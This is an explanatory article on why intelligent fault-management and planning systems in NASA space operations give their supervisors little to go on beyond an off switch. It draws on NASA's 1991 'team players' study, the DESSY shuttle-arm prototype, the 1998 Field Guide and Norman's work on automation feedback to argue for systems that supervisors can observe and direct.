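# Why intelligent systems in space operations often cannot be supervised or corrected by their users

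## What it means to supervise an intelligent system during a space mission

In space operations, an intelligent system is software that diagnoses faults, makes plans or chooses actions by reasoning over knowledge or a learned model, whereas conventional flight software follows a fixed list of commands. The system's supervisor is the person responsible for its results while it runs, who may be a flight controller, an astronaut or a test engineer. Space agencies have built intelligent systems since the 1980s, some for mission control and some for spacecraft. Many of these systems showed the supervisor little of their reasoning and provided no way to change it, a complaint that a NASA study recorded in 1991.

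### Mission control and fault management

Flight controllers are specialists who each watch one part of a spacecraft and decide how to respond to problems. They read telemetry, the measurements that the spacecraft radios to the ground, and compare it with what they expected. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorts their work during a flight into four functions. Monitoring means determining the spacecraft's state. Planning means setting out what the spacecraft will do and when. Execution means issuing commands and checking that they had the intended result. Fault management means detecting a failure, finding its cause, judging its effects and recovering from it, and the team often has to plan again afterward.

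In space shuttle mission control, the flight director had final responsibility for every decision. About sixteen controllers sat with the director in the "front room", each responsible for one group of systems, such as electrical power or payloads. More specialized colleagues supported them from "back rooms", and a single controller, known as CAPCOM, spoke to the crew. Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods describe this arrangement in *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, based on more than 130 hours of observing controllers in missions and simulations. NASA kept this layout for Artemis I, and its *Artemis I Mission Control at a Glance* lists a flight director and separate officers for propulsion, navigation, life support and other systems.

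A problem on the shuttle mission STS-62 shows how hard diagnosis can be. The mechanical systems controller and his support staff noticed that the inlet pressure of a fuel pump was cycling higher than they expected. He told the flight director and asked for the crew to open the fuel isolation valves to equalize the pressure between the fuel lines and the tank. The flight director approved, and CAPCOM relayed the request to the astronauts. That step and four later ones gave unexpected and contradictory results. Over several days, the controllers and the engineers who had designed the equipment produced nineteen competing hypotheses. They concluded that water had frozen in the fuel line and then thawed, a problem that hardly disturbed the mission. One rival explanation was a leak of hydrazine fuel that would start a fire on re-entry. Patterson and colleagues describe how other controllers could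 follow the discussion throughout on shared audio channels and speak up if they heard a mistake.

When something goes wrong on the International Space Station, the crew depends heavily on experts on the ground. More than 80 of them, across 22 console disciplines, are ready to respond, according to *Extreme Problem Solving* by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues. They diagnose the fault from telemetry, send the crew procedures and oversee each step. The astronauts often cannot see the data behind the procedures, and their training encourages them to follow instructions exactly.

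### Why NASA wanted intelligent systems

In the 1980s, when NASA was planning a permanent space station, people worried about the workload. In *AI Systems in the Space Station*, Mitchell pointed out that astronauts already spent a large share of their training learning to supervise and troubleshoot spacecraft subsystems. The station would have more subsystems, and engineers would keep reconfiguring it for years, so procedures and training would go out of date. Mitchell expected software supervisors to have a major effect on the reliability and cost of operations.

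Staffing was still a concern in 2001, when Patterson and Woods reported in *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control* growing interest in running normal operations with fewer people and calling in experts when trouble started. Distance was the other motive, since a crew far from Earth cannot rely on a roomful of specialists. It remains a motive today. According to NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026), fully autonomous operations require detecting faults and compensating for them without human intervention.

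### Four kinds of software

The simplest way to automate a spacecraft is a command sequence, a stored list of instructions that the onboard computer carries out in order. Magellan, which mapped Venus by radar, worked from one. *Magellan Switches to Safe Mode* (1990), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), reported that in November 1990 the spacecraft's computer found errors in a set of commands from Earth, halted the stored mapping sequence and turned off the radar. A sequence may be wrong, but a controller can read it line by line before it runs.

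An expert system applies rules that specialists have supplied, usually in the form "if this, then that". A hypothetical rule for the shuttle's fuel pump might be "if the inlet pressure is above its limit and the isolation valve is closed, then recommend opening the valve". The program matches its rules against incoming data and reports the results. A supervisor can easily check any single rule, but it is harder to foresee what several hundred rules will produce together or to know which situations no rule covers.

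A planner takes a list of tasks and computes a schedule that satisfies a set of constraints. Frank describes one that NASA tested on a simulated space habitat with no crew aboard. It scheduled power for 13 pieces of equipment over a two-hour period and computed a new schedule every five minutes, or sooner if a fault occurred. Nobody writes such a schedule in advance, so a supervisor can check it only after the planner has produced it. Some planners are designed to allow this. Ingham (2006), in *Goal-based Operations*, describes MAPGEN, a tool that Mars Exploration Rover staff used to plan activities and edit the plans.

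A model-based diagnosis program contains a description of how the equipment should behave and works backward from any mismatch. Mitchell explains the method with a small circuit. Three multipliers produce the values X, Y and Z, one adder computes F = X + Y, and another computes G = Y + Z. With the given inputs, F and G should both equal 12, but the measured values are F = 10 and G = 12, so the fault lies with the first adder, X or Y. A drop in Y from 6 to 4 would explain F, but it would also make G equal 10. Because G is still 12, the program eliminates Y and keeps the other two candidates. This elimination holds only if the circuit has a single fault. Mitchell adds that real circuits also respond to heat and to how close together their parts are. Diagrams usually leave out these effects, which matter most when something has broken.

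NASA's Advanced Caution and Warning System, which Frank also describes, used the same approach on a far larger scale. Using data from the first test flight of the Orion capsule, it checked about 2,500 telemetry items once a second against roughly 3,500 possible failures. Flight controllers who evaluated it thought it would help them understand failures faster, given adequate training and familiarity. No controller could retrace that many comparisons by hand during a flight, so the supervisor depends on whatever part of the reasoning the program displays.

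### Timed commands and goals

Planning software also changes what people send to a spacecraft. Hart, Mishkin and colleagues (2007), in *A Customer View of Goal-Based Operations for Human Space Exploration*, define goal-based operations as specifying what the spacecraft should accomplish without specifying how. *Remote Agent Experiment Validation*, a NASA report on software that flew in 1999, gives the example of telling a spacecraft to photograph certain asteroids over the next week and to thrust 90% of the time.

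In an invented example, a spacecraft has to turn its antenna toward Earth before a radio session that runs from 14:10 to 15:00. Operators might send timed commands, such as "at 14:00:00, fire thrusters 2 and 7 for three seconds" and "at 14:08:00, fire thrusters 1 and 8 for three seconds to stop the rotation." Or they might send a goal, such as "keep the antenna within half a degree of Earth from 14:10 to 15:00." This goal fits a definition that Ingham takes from JPL's Mission Data System, in which a goal is a constraint on a state variable. Here the variable is the angle θ between the antenna and the direction of Earth, and the constraint is θ ≤ 0.5° for the whole session.

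If thruster 2 fails, the timed commands run anyway and leave the antenna pointing the wrong way. Software that works from the goal can try another combination of thrusters, but the controller who sent the goal no longer knows which thrusters will fire or when.

### What "real time" adds

Flight controllers usually cannot shut down a spacecraft to look for a fault, the way a mechanic can switch off an engine. The spacecraft keeps moving, heating, cooling and using power while they work out what is wrong. A diagnosis that was right ten minutes ago may no longer be right, and a slow answer can be as harmful as a wrong one.

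The data can also be wrong. Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter once rebooted its computer while it was behind Mars as seen from Earth. JPL reported that engineers had identified a cosmic ray as one possible cause. It could have produced a false voltage reading for nine microseconds, long enough to trigger the reboot. An intelligent system that accepts such a reading can reach a wrong conclusion even if its reasoning is sound.

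Communication delay also makes it harder to supervise a system from Earth. A signal between Earth and Mars can take up to 20 minutes each way, so a question and its answer can take 40. NASA tested the effect of delay in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat, with delays of up to 5 seconds for the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars. Frank reports that mental workload generally rose with the delay for both the crew and the flight controllers. It fell when both groups had planning and fault-management software. But they received new displays and new communication rules at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the software.

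### Observing, predicting, correcting and stopping

Supervising an intelligent system can mean observing, predicting, correcting or stopping it. Observing means seeing what the system is doing and what its conclusions are based on. Predicting means knowing what it will do next. Correcting means changing its inputs, conclusions, goals or methods while it keeps running. Stopping means shutting it down.

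If a diagnosis program had been running during STS-62 and had reported a hydrazine leak, a controller able to observe the program could have seen which pressure readings pointed to a leak and which other explanations it had eliminated. A controller able to predict its behavior would have known what it would recommend if the pressure rose again. To correct the program, the controller might have marked one sensor as unreliable and had it redo the diagnosis without that sensor.

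A controller with only an off switch could do none of this. If the screen shows only the program's conclusion, a true report of a leak looks the same as a false one, so the controller has no good basis for deciding whether to use the switch. Turning the program off would not help much either, because the pressure would still be odd, the nineteen hypotheses would still be open, and any sound work the program had done would be lost. In *Issues on Combining Human and Non-Human Intelligence*, written at NASA's Ames Research Center around 1990, Statler and Connors saw little point in praising human creativity "if the human doesn't know when to take control".

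A race car that compensated automatically for brake failures illustrates the problem. When one brake failed, the car adjusted. A second failed shortly afterwards, and the extra load quickly caused a third to fail. The driver noticed nothing until the fourth brake failed. The automation worked at every step, but the driver had no sign that it was compensating.

The technology of the time allowed users to correct an intelligent system. Mitchell describes LEAP, a program from the mid-1980s that suggested ways to build parts of a digital circuit. The user could accept a suggestion, or undo it and draw that part by hand. LEAP then formed a new rule from the hand-drawn version. It was a research prototype that no large group of users had tried, and circuit designers can pause to think. Mitchell also expected people to let a system do more without approval as they learned its limits, an idea that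 engineers later developed as adjustable autonomy.

### Safe mode and the off switch

A spacecraft can stop normal operations on its own by entering safe mode, a minimal operating state in which it protects itself and waits for instructions. Engineers program safe mode as a fallback for conditions to which the software has no more specific response. Juno entered it twice during a close pass by Jupiter in April 2025. Each time, according to JPL's *NASA’s Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025), it rebooted its computer, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna toward Earth.

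Controllers need information to bring a spacecraft out of safe mode. Mars Odyssey once spent about 21 hours in safe mode after adjusting its orbit. Its computer had not rebooted, so diagnostic data were still in memory. According to JPL's *Mars Odyssey Mission Status Report*, controllers analyzed those data before commanding the orbiter out of safe mode.

A system can also stop at a bad moment. On 21 November 2026, the European-Japanese spacecraft BepiColombo fired its thrusters to enter orbit around Mercury. The burn ended early, and controllers found the spacecraft in safe mode when they regained contact. ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* traces the problem to a software glitch. Emily B's (2026) *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn* reports that the burn achieved 77% of the planned change in velocity, enough for a 75-hour orbit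 instead of the planned 58-hour one. Later burns can make up the difference because the plan already included many of them. A mission that relied on one long burn would have had less room to recover.

Switching off an intelligent system is different from switching off the equipment it controls. If controllers shut down the diagnosis program for Orion, the capsule flies on and they have one aid fewer. The habitat planner is a harder case because the equipment depends on its schedule. One constraint in that test was that a system could not stay off for more than 30 minutes. If the planner stopped while such a system was off, somebody would have at most half an hour to notice and turn the system back on, a job the planner had been doing out of sight.

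### An early warning

Statler and Connors had seen a similar problem in aircraft. They worried that adding AI subsystems without understanding the people who would work with them "can exacerbate operational problems". Cockpit designers had already given pilots more data than they could absorb. The F-18 fighter's three screens could show 675 acronyms and 177 symbols. AI seemed a natural way to filter this data, but pilots of the newest airliners were complaining that each automatic device needed attention of its own. In the researchers' experience, automation usually changed where human error occurred and what its consequences were. People also became unwilling to question a machine that seemed reliable, much as junior crew members hesitate to challenge a captain.

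Most of this evidence came from aviation, and Statler and Connors acknowledged that experience with automation in space was still limited. But their criticism of developers applied directly to space systems. Developers had tended to consider an AI system acceptable once it reached operational use. Statler and Connors wanted them to test how well people and software performed together, compared with each alone. In general, they argued, the combination would justify its cost only if it outperformed both.

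## NASA's 1991 study of fault-management systems and the "magical system" complaint

Around the time Statler and Connors were writing about cockpits, another group was studying intelligent systems for fault management. It included Jane Malin of NASA's Johnson Space Center, Debra Schreckenghost of the research contractor MITRE, and David Woods of Ohio State University. Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues (1991) published their initial results as a NASA technical memorandum, *Making intelligent systems team players*. They wanted to help designers build software that people could work with while a fault was developing.

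NASA also issued a shorter companion, *Making intelligent systems team players: Overview for designers*. It covers what makes an intelligent system a team player and how common design problems make such systems less reliable and harder to use.

### Fifteen systems

*Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management* (Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery, 1992) describes the method most fully. Three members of the project wrote the paper and presented it at a NASA and Air Force workshop in July 1991. It appears in the workshop's proceedings, *Fifth Annual Workshop on Space Operations Applications and Research (SOAR '91)* (Krishen, 1992).

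The researchers chose fifteen intelligent systems from the Space Shuttle, Space Station and unmanned spacecraft programs, and from military and advanced aircraft. They interviewed developers and users, watched demonstrations and read whatever documentation existed. They also helped design one of the systems, DESSY (Decision Support System), which monitored part of the shuttle's robotic arm.

The workshop paper names only one system in the study, DESSY. It describes problems the researchers found in the group, but not what the users of each system could see or change. It also gives no count of how many of the fifteen systems had a particular problem, so it supports the claim that these problems occurred in NASA's systems, but not any claim about how common they were.

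The 1991 study describes its results as preliminary. It relied on case studies and did not compare two versions of a system under controlled conditions. Case studies can reveal that an operator has no way to correct a program and can suggest a remedy, but they cannot show how many faults operators would diagnose faster or more accurately with that remedy. Demonstrations have a further weakness as evidence, because they usually use cases the developers prepared, and problems in this field tend to start in other cases.

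### The phrases "magical system" and "team player"

A "magical system" is an intelligent system that gives answers or takes actions without showing how it reached them, so its supervisor can only accept the result or switch the system off. The phrase has no confirmed source and does not appear in the workshop paper, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a quotation from Malin's group.

The nearest wording in the workshop paper is a quotation from C. Marshall, who wrote in the *Human Factors Society Bulletin* in 1991 about human factors specialists, who study how well equipment suits its users. Marshall described a common belief that developers should bring in these specialists late, to "sprinkle magic dust on the interface or workstation". "Magic" here refers to a finishing touch that developers expect from a specialist, not to software with hidden reasoning.

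The two complaints are still related. Developers who first think about the user when the program is almost finished have already decided what it will record and discard. A specialist who arrives at that point can rearrange the screen but has little chance of making the program's reasoning visible.

The phrase "team player" is easier to trace, since it appears in the title of the 1991 memorandum. According to the workshop paper, the project aimed to help developers make intelligent systems better team players, meaning software that shares the work of monitoring and control with people and exchanges the information that both need. Woods continued to use the phrase. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two properties that designers have to build in from the beginning: observability, which covers both observing and predicting, and directability,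 the ability to redirect the automation. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, by Klein, Woods and colleagues, applied the idea to automation in general.

### Restarting a program to correct it

The workshop paper gives one detailed example of the complaint. Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery say an intelligent system can become "disoriented" when it pursues an unproductive explanation or fails to consider a likely one. In their example, an operator has worked out the probable fault and knows how to correct it, but has no way to tell the program. The program keeps investigating the wrong causes even after the operator has corrected the real fault, so the operator has to restart it.

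Suppose a pump has stopped because a power relay failed, but the program's list of suspects contains the motor, a valve and a sensor. The operator recognizes the relay problem from an earlier mission and switches to a backup relay, and the pump starts again. But the program gets stuck testing the motor, valve and sensor because its knowledge base, the store of facts and conclusions it reasons from, still contains the conclusions it drew while the relay was broken. Restarting the program clears the wrong conclusions, along with any correct ones.

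In the study's improved version, the operator can alter the program's hypotheses. The operator tells the program about the fault and repairs it, and normal processing continues. The study also suggests letting the operator tell the program which hypothesis to investigate first, specify an alternative solution or switch the program to a different method of reasoning.

The 1991 study points out that these options are useful only to an operator who understands the program's reasoning strategy. An operator who cannot see why the program suspects the valve has no good grounds for removing the valve from the list. Operators therefore need to observe a program's reasoning in order to correct it, and adding an "edit" button to an opaque program does not solve much. The study also recognizes that intervening carries its own risk, since the operator may be wrong.

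NASA's 1991 study left part of the problem to future research. Designers needed ways to make intelligent systems easier to interrupt and redirect, and a vocabulary that let users advise a program without knowing how its code worked. Few flight controllers could have edited an expert system's rules during a mission.

The example is an illustration for designers. The study does not identify a system in which it happened or say how often operators had to restart one.

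### Why better screens were not enough

Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery traced such problems to developers confusing two kinds of design. User interface design deals with displays and controls, such as the color of an icon or the position of a menu. Human-computer interaction, as they used the term, deals with the information that the person and the software must exchange to do the job. Developers who made this mistake could spend a long time on icons and menus without ever asking what a controller needed to know to make a good decision.

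The distinction matters because a screen can display only what the program has produced and kept. A later guide from the same group illustrates this with a hypothetical design meeting. A program times a motor driving a piece of equipment, and the proposed display shows the total time once the motor has stopped. A user objects that he needs to see the time while the motor is running. Another team member suggests showing the expected time as well. The user agrees and asks for two expected times, because the equipment can run on one motor or two.

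These changes mainly affect the information the program provides, not the display's appearance. The program has to report the elapsed time continually, and it needs an expected value for each motor configuration. If the designers had already settled on a program that reported only the final time, redrawing the display would not have helped the user, because the motor would have finished or failed to finish before any number appeared.

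Schreckenghost and Malin (1993) wrote in a conference abstract, *User as intelligent agent*, that many apparent interface problems with intelligent systems are really information problems.

Ordinary development practice encouraged the confusion. Engineers begin a large software project by writing functional requirements, which define what the program must do. The workshop paper cites C. M. Mitchell's 1987 observation that these documents rarely specified the information human operators would need. Engineers tended to treat users' needs as constraints on the finished product, like speed or memory, and to deal with them late. In effect, they designed a program to run by itself and then considered how a person would work with it.

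Intelligent systems made the omission more serious. Conventional monitoring software might show a controller a pressure and a temperature and leave the controller to interpret them. An intelligent system can report that a valve has failed, which is more useful if it is true. But the program can go wrong as well as the valve, so the controller now has to monitor both.

### The user as a member of the team

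The project instead proposed treating the user as an agent within the system. An agent is any participant, human or software, that can do part of the work. Designers would start with the whole job of monitoring equipment and managing faults, then decide which agent should do each part.

Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery divided this process into five stages. Designers first describe the job as goals and actions, without assigning any of them to a person or a program. They then list the available resources, including what each agent can do and what data it can get, and constraints such as missing data. Third, they assign the actions and add coordination tasks, such as telling another agent that a test has finished. Fourth, they try out this division of work on realistic sequences of events, both normal and abnormal. Finally, they use these trials to work out what information the software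 and its display must provide.

In the pump example, "find out why the pump stopped" is a goal, and "check whether the relay has power" is one action toward it. The program may be able to check the relay if it has a sensor there. Otherwise, the controller has to check another way, and the program must be able to receive the answer. A designer who follows the stages in order would discover the need for that input before anybody wrote the diagnostic rules. In the conventional order, the need is discovered when a controller tries to tell the finished program about the relay.

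Calling the user an agent could suggest that the person and the program are equals. Schreckenghost and Malin avoided this by giving the person two roles: managing faults together with the software, and supervising the software. Sharing a diagnosis requires knowing the current suspected causes, while supervising also requires knowing whether the program is still receiving good data and whether its latest conclusion makes sense.

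Managing the program also takes time, as pilots had found with cockpit automation, and it may take the most time when a fault has already made the controller busy. The 1991 design method at least accounted for this work by requiring designers to list coordination as a task and assign it to someone. The workshop paper reports no test of whether the total workload went up or down.

The authors believed their guidance would apply to other complex software in which people and programs share work under time limits and the data may be incomplete. But they had studied only real-time fault management, and they acknowledged that a reader might wonder how far the conclusions extended.

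### DESSY and the shuttle's arm

The researchers tried their advice by helping to build a prototype of DESSY with the User-Intelligent System Interface Toolkit (UISIT), a set of software tools they were developing. UISIT kept a separate module that defined every item of information passing between the reasoning software and the display. One designer could work on the diagnostic rules and another on the screens, and either could see from the module what the other needed. If one had to change an item, both knew they had to discuss it.

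A sample from the module describes a mechanism that can be stowed or deployed. It has separate entries for the mechanism's command ("stow" or "deploy"), state and status. If the command is "deploy" and the state remains "stowed", a controller can see that the mechanism has not responded. With only a single warning light labeled "arm fault", the controller would have to find that out from other data.

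The same module held the information while the program was running, which made it hard for the design document and the working software to diverge, as they often do when engineers keep them in separate files.

DESSY also had to handle gaps in its data. The shuttle sometimes lost contact with the ground for a few minutes, and the crew might move the arm during that time. When the signal returned, the arm would appear to have jumped to a new position. A program that required each step in order could flag this normal movement as a fault. The designers included this situation in their test scenarios early on and reported that this made DESSY more robust.

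Some normal operations could cause similar confusion. The end effector, the device at the tip of the arm, ordinarily grapples a payload and later releases it. During a checkout there is no payload, so the sequence of events differs slightly, and the crew often tests backup equipment that is otherwise idle. The designers treated these checkouts as separate scenarios.

DESSY is limited as evidence for the project's method because the people who recommended the method also built the tools and helped design the system on which they tried them. Their account shows that a team could follow the advice on a real NASA project, but it does not include error rates or diagnosis times for controllers working with and without DESSY.

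### The remedies in the 1998 Field Guide

Seven years later, Thronesbery and Malin (1998) described in *Field Guide for Designing Human Interaction With Intelligent Systems* how their group designed software for shuttle flight controllers. Much of the guide is practical advice on running a project, and it presents the 1991 ideas in a form that a new design team member could use.

Thronesbery and Malin advised designers to show users the evidence by summarizing what the intelligent system was doing and keeping the raw data available at all times. They also suggested ways to check whether a display showed enough. For example, the designer can ask a controller, as a simulated switch failure begins, whether the display lets them recognize the problem, distinguish it from other failures and decide what to do. The design has a gap if the controller can answer only by trusting the program's conclusion.

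Intermediate conclusions belong on the display for the same reason. In the pump example, "the relay has power" would be an intermediate conclusion and "the motor has failed" the final one. A controller who knows the relay is dead can immediately see that the first is wrong but may find the second reasonable.

In their guide, Thronesbery and Malin told designers to write test scenarios for equipment failures, user errors and errors by the intelligent system itself. "It may be painful to admit," they wrote, "but your intelligent system will make mistakes." The scenarios should let users reject a single conclusion or take over one of the system's tasks. Thronesbery and Malin treated such corrections as part of normal use, which users might need to make even when the software was working properly. They thought seeing this demonstrated would build users' confidence.

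However, overriding one of a program's conclusions may not correct its diagnosis. Suppose the program has concluded that a sensor is reliable and used its readings to diagnose a fault in the motor. If the controller rejects the conclusion about the sensor but the program leaves the motor diagnosis unchanged, the controller has corrected only the display. The 1991 restart example set a higher standard because the program continued its work from the corrected information.

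For handing over a task midway, the guide recommends control modes, which set how much the software may do without the user. This is an early version of adjustable autonomy, which Schreckenghost also pursued in control software for life-support equipment. Thronesbery and Malin compared the software to a new human assistant, who starts with a few tasks and gets more after showing competence. In a crisis, the senior partner makes the hardest decisions.

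A controller who takes over the motor timing from the software after 20 seconds needs to know that 20 seconds have passed and whether one motor or two are running. With only an off switch, the controller would have to start timing from zero in the middle of the drive. The guide's advice on summaries and raw data therefore also applies to handovers, because the person taking over needs to know how far the software has got. When the software has to interrupt someone, it should also help that person respond, for instance by marking how urgent the message is.

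### Drawing the screens before writing the code

The remaining remedy was to design the interaction before the reasoning code was settled. Thronesbery and Malin recommended starting with a storyboard, a series of sketches showing what the user would see as a particular fault developed, usually with no working software behind it. Designers go through the sketches with a controller to find missing information, which they can add at this stage in a few minutes with a pencil.

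The team then builds working prototypes, first to check that it has understood which tasks need support, and then to find a useful way to support them. It leaves display details until later. If the project depends on a difficult technique in the reasoning software, however, the guide advises trying that technique early, before the team has spent its budget on other things.

The group later changed its approach to writing requirements. In 1991 the researchers wanted designers to add the user's information needs to the functional requirements at the beginning of a project. By 1998 Thronesbery and Malin thought writing detailed requirements that early was a misuse of time for innovative software. Controllers who had never used an intelligent system could not say in advance what they wanted from one, and developers were often unsure what they could build. Instead, the team would agree on goals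 at the start, learn the details from successive prototypes and write the full requirements near the end.

The purpose of both positions is to find out what the user needs while the software can still change, but under the later one, designers accept that their first answer will probably be wrong. The later position also depends heavily on having a controller on the design team, so the software may come to suit that one person. Thronesbery and Malin called this "design by Mikey likes it" and countered it with formal evaluations by controllers who had not worked on the design.

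These evaluations could include response times and counts of correct answers, but their main purpose was to improve the next prototype. The guide presents its methods as the working experience of one group at Johnson Space Center. It is good evidence of what experienced designers recommended, but much weaker evidence of how much their methods improved fault management.

### Instructions that controllers could edit

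By 2003 Malin's group was working on software that flight controllers could change without a programmer. *Agent-Supported Mission Operations Teamwork*, a set of slides by Malin (2003), lists "easy to use, supervise and direct" as a goal for the automation. One of the group's programs monitored incoming data for events the user had specified and carried out the user's instructions when they occurred, such as making a log entry or notifying a colleague.

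The slides illustrate this with a nitrogen tank that had refilled several times in 24 hours, which suggested a leak. To test for one, a controller refills the tank and measures how quickly the pressure falls. The program has instructions to record when the pressure reaches 190 and then 185 pounds per square inch, and to calculate the rate of loss. The controller then decides that a third measurement, at 187, would make the test more precise, and so opens the instructions in an editor, copies one, changes the pressure and loads the new version into the program.

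Letting the controller change the program's method goes further than the correction in the 1991 example, where the operator supplied a fact that the program lacked. The controller can change the method because the instructions are readable and each one does a small, definite job. A diagnosis program with thousands of interacting rules would be much harder for controllers to change, and the nitrogen test does not show that they could.

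The group also tested a related tool, an electronic log for flight controllers. Four controllers tried its functions and gave interviews, and the researchers videotaped the sessions to find where people had difficulty. According to Malin's slides, the purpose was to identify improvements to the prototype, not to compare its performance with other software.

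## Why an opaque system leaves its supervisor only the off switch

To correct an intelligent system while it runs, a supervisor must be able to find the error and enter a correction. A supervisor who can't do both must either accept the output or shut the program down, the choice that NASA's 1991 study objected to. An invented case shows how this happens.

### A faulty sensor and a healthy pump

Suppose a pump circulates coolant past a spacecraft's electronics. A diagnosis program monitors the pump using a pressure sensor at its outlet, a flow meter farther along the pipe, and a gauge for the current that the motor draws. The program reports that the pump is failing and recommends switching to the backup.

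The flight controller doubts this because the pressure sensor has read low for two days, and the engineers who built it have said to ignore it. But the program's knowledge base still lists the sensor as working.

To find the error, the controller has to see which readings the conclusion depends on. A useful display would show that the pressure is well below expected while the flow and motor current are normal. It would also show that the program ranked a sensor fault second because its rules treat sensor faults as rarer than pump faults. A controller who knows about the sensor could spot the mistake in seconds.

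A short command fixes this by marking the pressure sensor as bad and rerunning the diagnosis. The program then discards that reading and everything it inferred from it, assesses the pump by flow and current alone, and withdraws the recommendation to switch pumps. If the pump does fail next week, the program can still detect the failure.

Suppose the system has the command but not the display. This controller already suspects the sensor, and could issue the command anyway to see whether the diagnosis changes. A colleague on the next shift who had not heard about the sensor would have no reason to pick it out from hundreds of others.

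With the display but no command, the controller can see the mistake but cannot remove it. The alarm returns every time the program runs. The controller can learn to ignore it, but a real pump failure would trigger the same alarm.

Without either, the controller has only the message. They can accept it, shutting down a healthy pump and relying on the spare, or switch the program off and lose its checks on everything else it monitors. They could also look up the flow and current on another screen and diagnose the pump by hand, but then the program has saved no work.

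### What each alarm is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows when the off switch is the sensible choice. Let q be the probability that a diagnosis is wrong. A correct diagnosis saves the controller b minutes of work, and a wrong one costs c minutes. If the controller can neither check nor correct the program, it is worth using only if

(1 − q)b > qc

Suppose the program is wrong one time in ten, saves the controller b = 2 minutes when it is right and wastes c = 30 minutes when it is wrong. On average, it saves 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 minutes per alarm and wastes 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes. The controller therefore loses an average of 1.2 minutes per alarm and would do better to turn the program off. With these values of b and c, the program is worth running only if it is wrong less than about 6% of the time.

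Now suppose the controller can inspect the evidence, which takes v minutes per alarm, and that correcting an error cuts its cost from c to k. The average gain is

(1 − q)b − qk − v

If inspection takes half a minute and correcting an error takes 5 minutes, the program saves 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8 minutes per alarm. This makes it worth using at error rates up to about 21%, even though it is no more accurate than before.

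The gain disappears once inspection takes more than 1.3 minutes, so a display that takes two minutes to read leaves the controller worse off than having no program. Inspection time is also the best argument for not checking a reliable system. Checking saves time only if v is less than q(c − k), the average saving from catching errors. With an error rate of 1%, that saving is only 15 seconds per alarm, less than the half minute that checking takes.

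| Error rate | Gain per alarm without checking (minutes) | Gain per alarm with checking and correction (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.68 | 1.43 |
| 2% | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 10% | −1.20 | 0.80 |
| 20% | −4.40 | 0.10 |

The formula assumes that every error has the same cost, but a rare error that loses the spacecraft could justify inspecting even a very reliable program. It also assumes that inspection always finds the error. If the controller catches only a fraction d of the errors, the average error costs dk + (1 − d)c. At an error rate of 10%, the controller must then catch at least 68% of the errors to break even.

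### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that automation gave aircraft crews too little feedback, or continuing information about what it was doing. He disagreed with critics who often blamed accidents in highly automated aircraft on too much automation. He thought automation usually did its job well under normal conditions, but when it reached its limits, the crew had to take over without knowing what had been going on.

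One of his examples was a China Airlines flight from Taipei to Los Angeles in February 1985. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust tended to turn and roll the airplane to the right, and the autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the left, eventually by 22.9 degrees. The autopilot could not use the rudder, which pilots are trained to use when an engine fails.

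The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds he disconnected the autopilot so that he could lower the nose faster. By then the airplane had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right, and he had not noticed. It went into a dive, and he did not stabilize it until about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

When the captain used the off switch, he took manual control of an airplane that was already rolling over. The investigators thought that what he did next probably made things worse. The training manual had a better procedure, which was to adjust the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centered before disconnecting the autopilot. But the captain did not realize that he needed to make this correction.

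Norman asked what would have happened if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have said, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Both relieve the captain of flying, but only the first officer is likely to mention that something is odd.

The Safety Board put more of the responsibility on the captain. It found that the probable cause was his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. There is a good case for this view, because the instrument that showed the roll was right beside the airspeed indicator he was watching. But the Board also wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, which is close to Norman's point.

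Norman accepted that the crew technically had the information, since the autopilot moved the same wheel that the pilots used, but he doubted that people would notice it. In another incident, an autopilot compensated for a fuel leak that had made one wing lighter, and the crew overlooked the turned wheel until the second officer mentioned a strange fuel reading. Norman took part in an informal repeat of this incident in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer in the simulator also missed the turned wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

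Norman also described a 1979 crash in which automation played no part. The captain of a commuter airplane became incapacitated during the landing, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer made most of the required callouts and got no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied, so the silence did not seem unusual. Norman took this as evidence that the underlying problem was missing feedback rather than automation itself.

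He said designers leave feedback out because "the automation itself doesn't need it!" An engineer building a device to keep an airplane level has finished when the airplane stays level. Malin's group found much the same habit in NASA's software projects.

Norman did not think more alarms would solve the problem, because each alarm typically went off at a single fixed threshold and cockpits already had too many unreliable ones. He wanted something closer to the informal talk of a good crew, but admitted that nobody knew how to build it. A programmer could easily write a warning for an autopilot that was correcting more and more, but not for a problem nobody had foreseen. Existing attempts gave the crew either too little information or too much unwanted comment. Unwanted comment is also a problem in the pump example, because it increases v, the time the controller spends on each alarm.

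Norman chose his cases to support an argument. They show that silent compensation can hide a growing problem, but not how often this happens or how many accidents better feedback would prevent.

### Observability and directability as design requirements

The controller who could see the bad pressure reading but had no command to exclude it needed more than feedback. This is why Christoffersen and Woods required automation to be directable as well as observable. They also objected to attributing every failure to human error. In their view, many of these systems work only because people find ways around machines that give little feedback.

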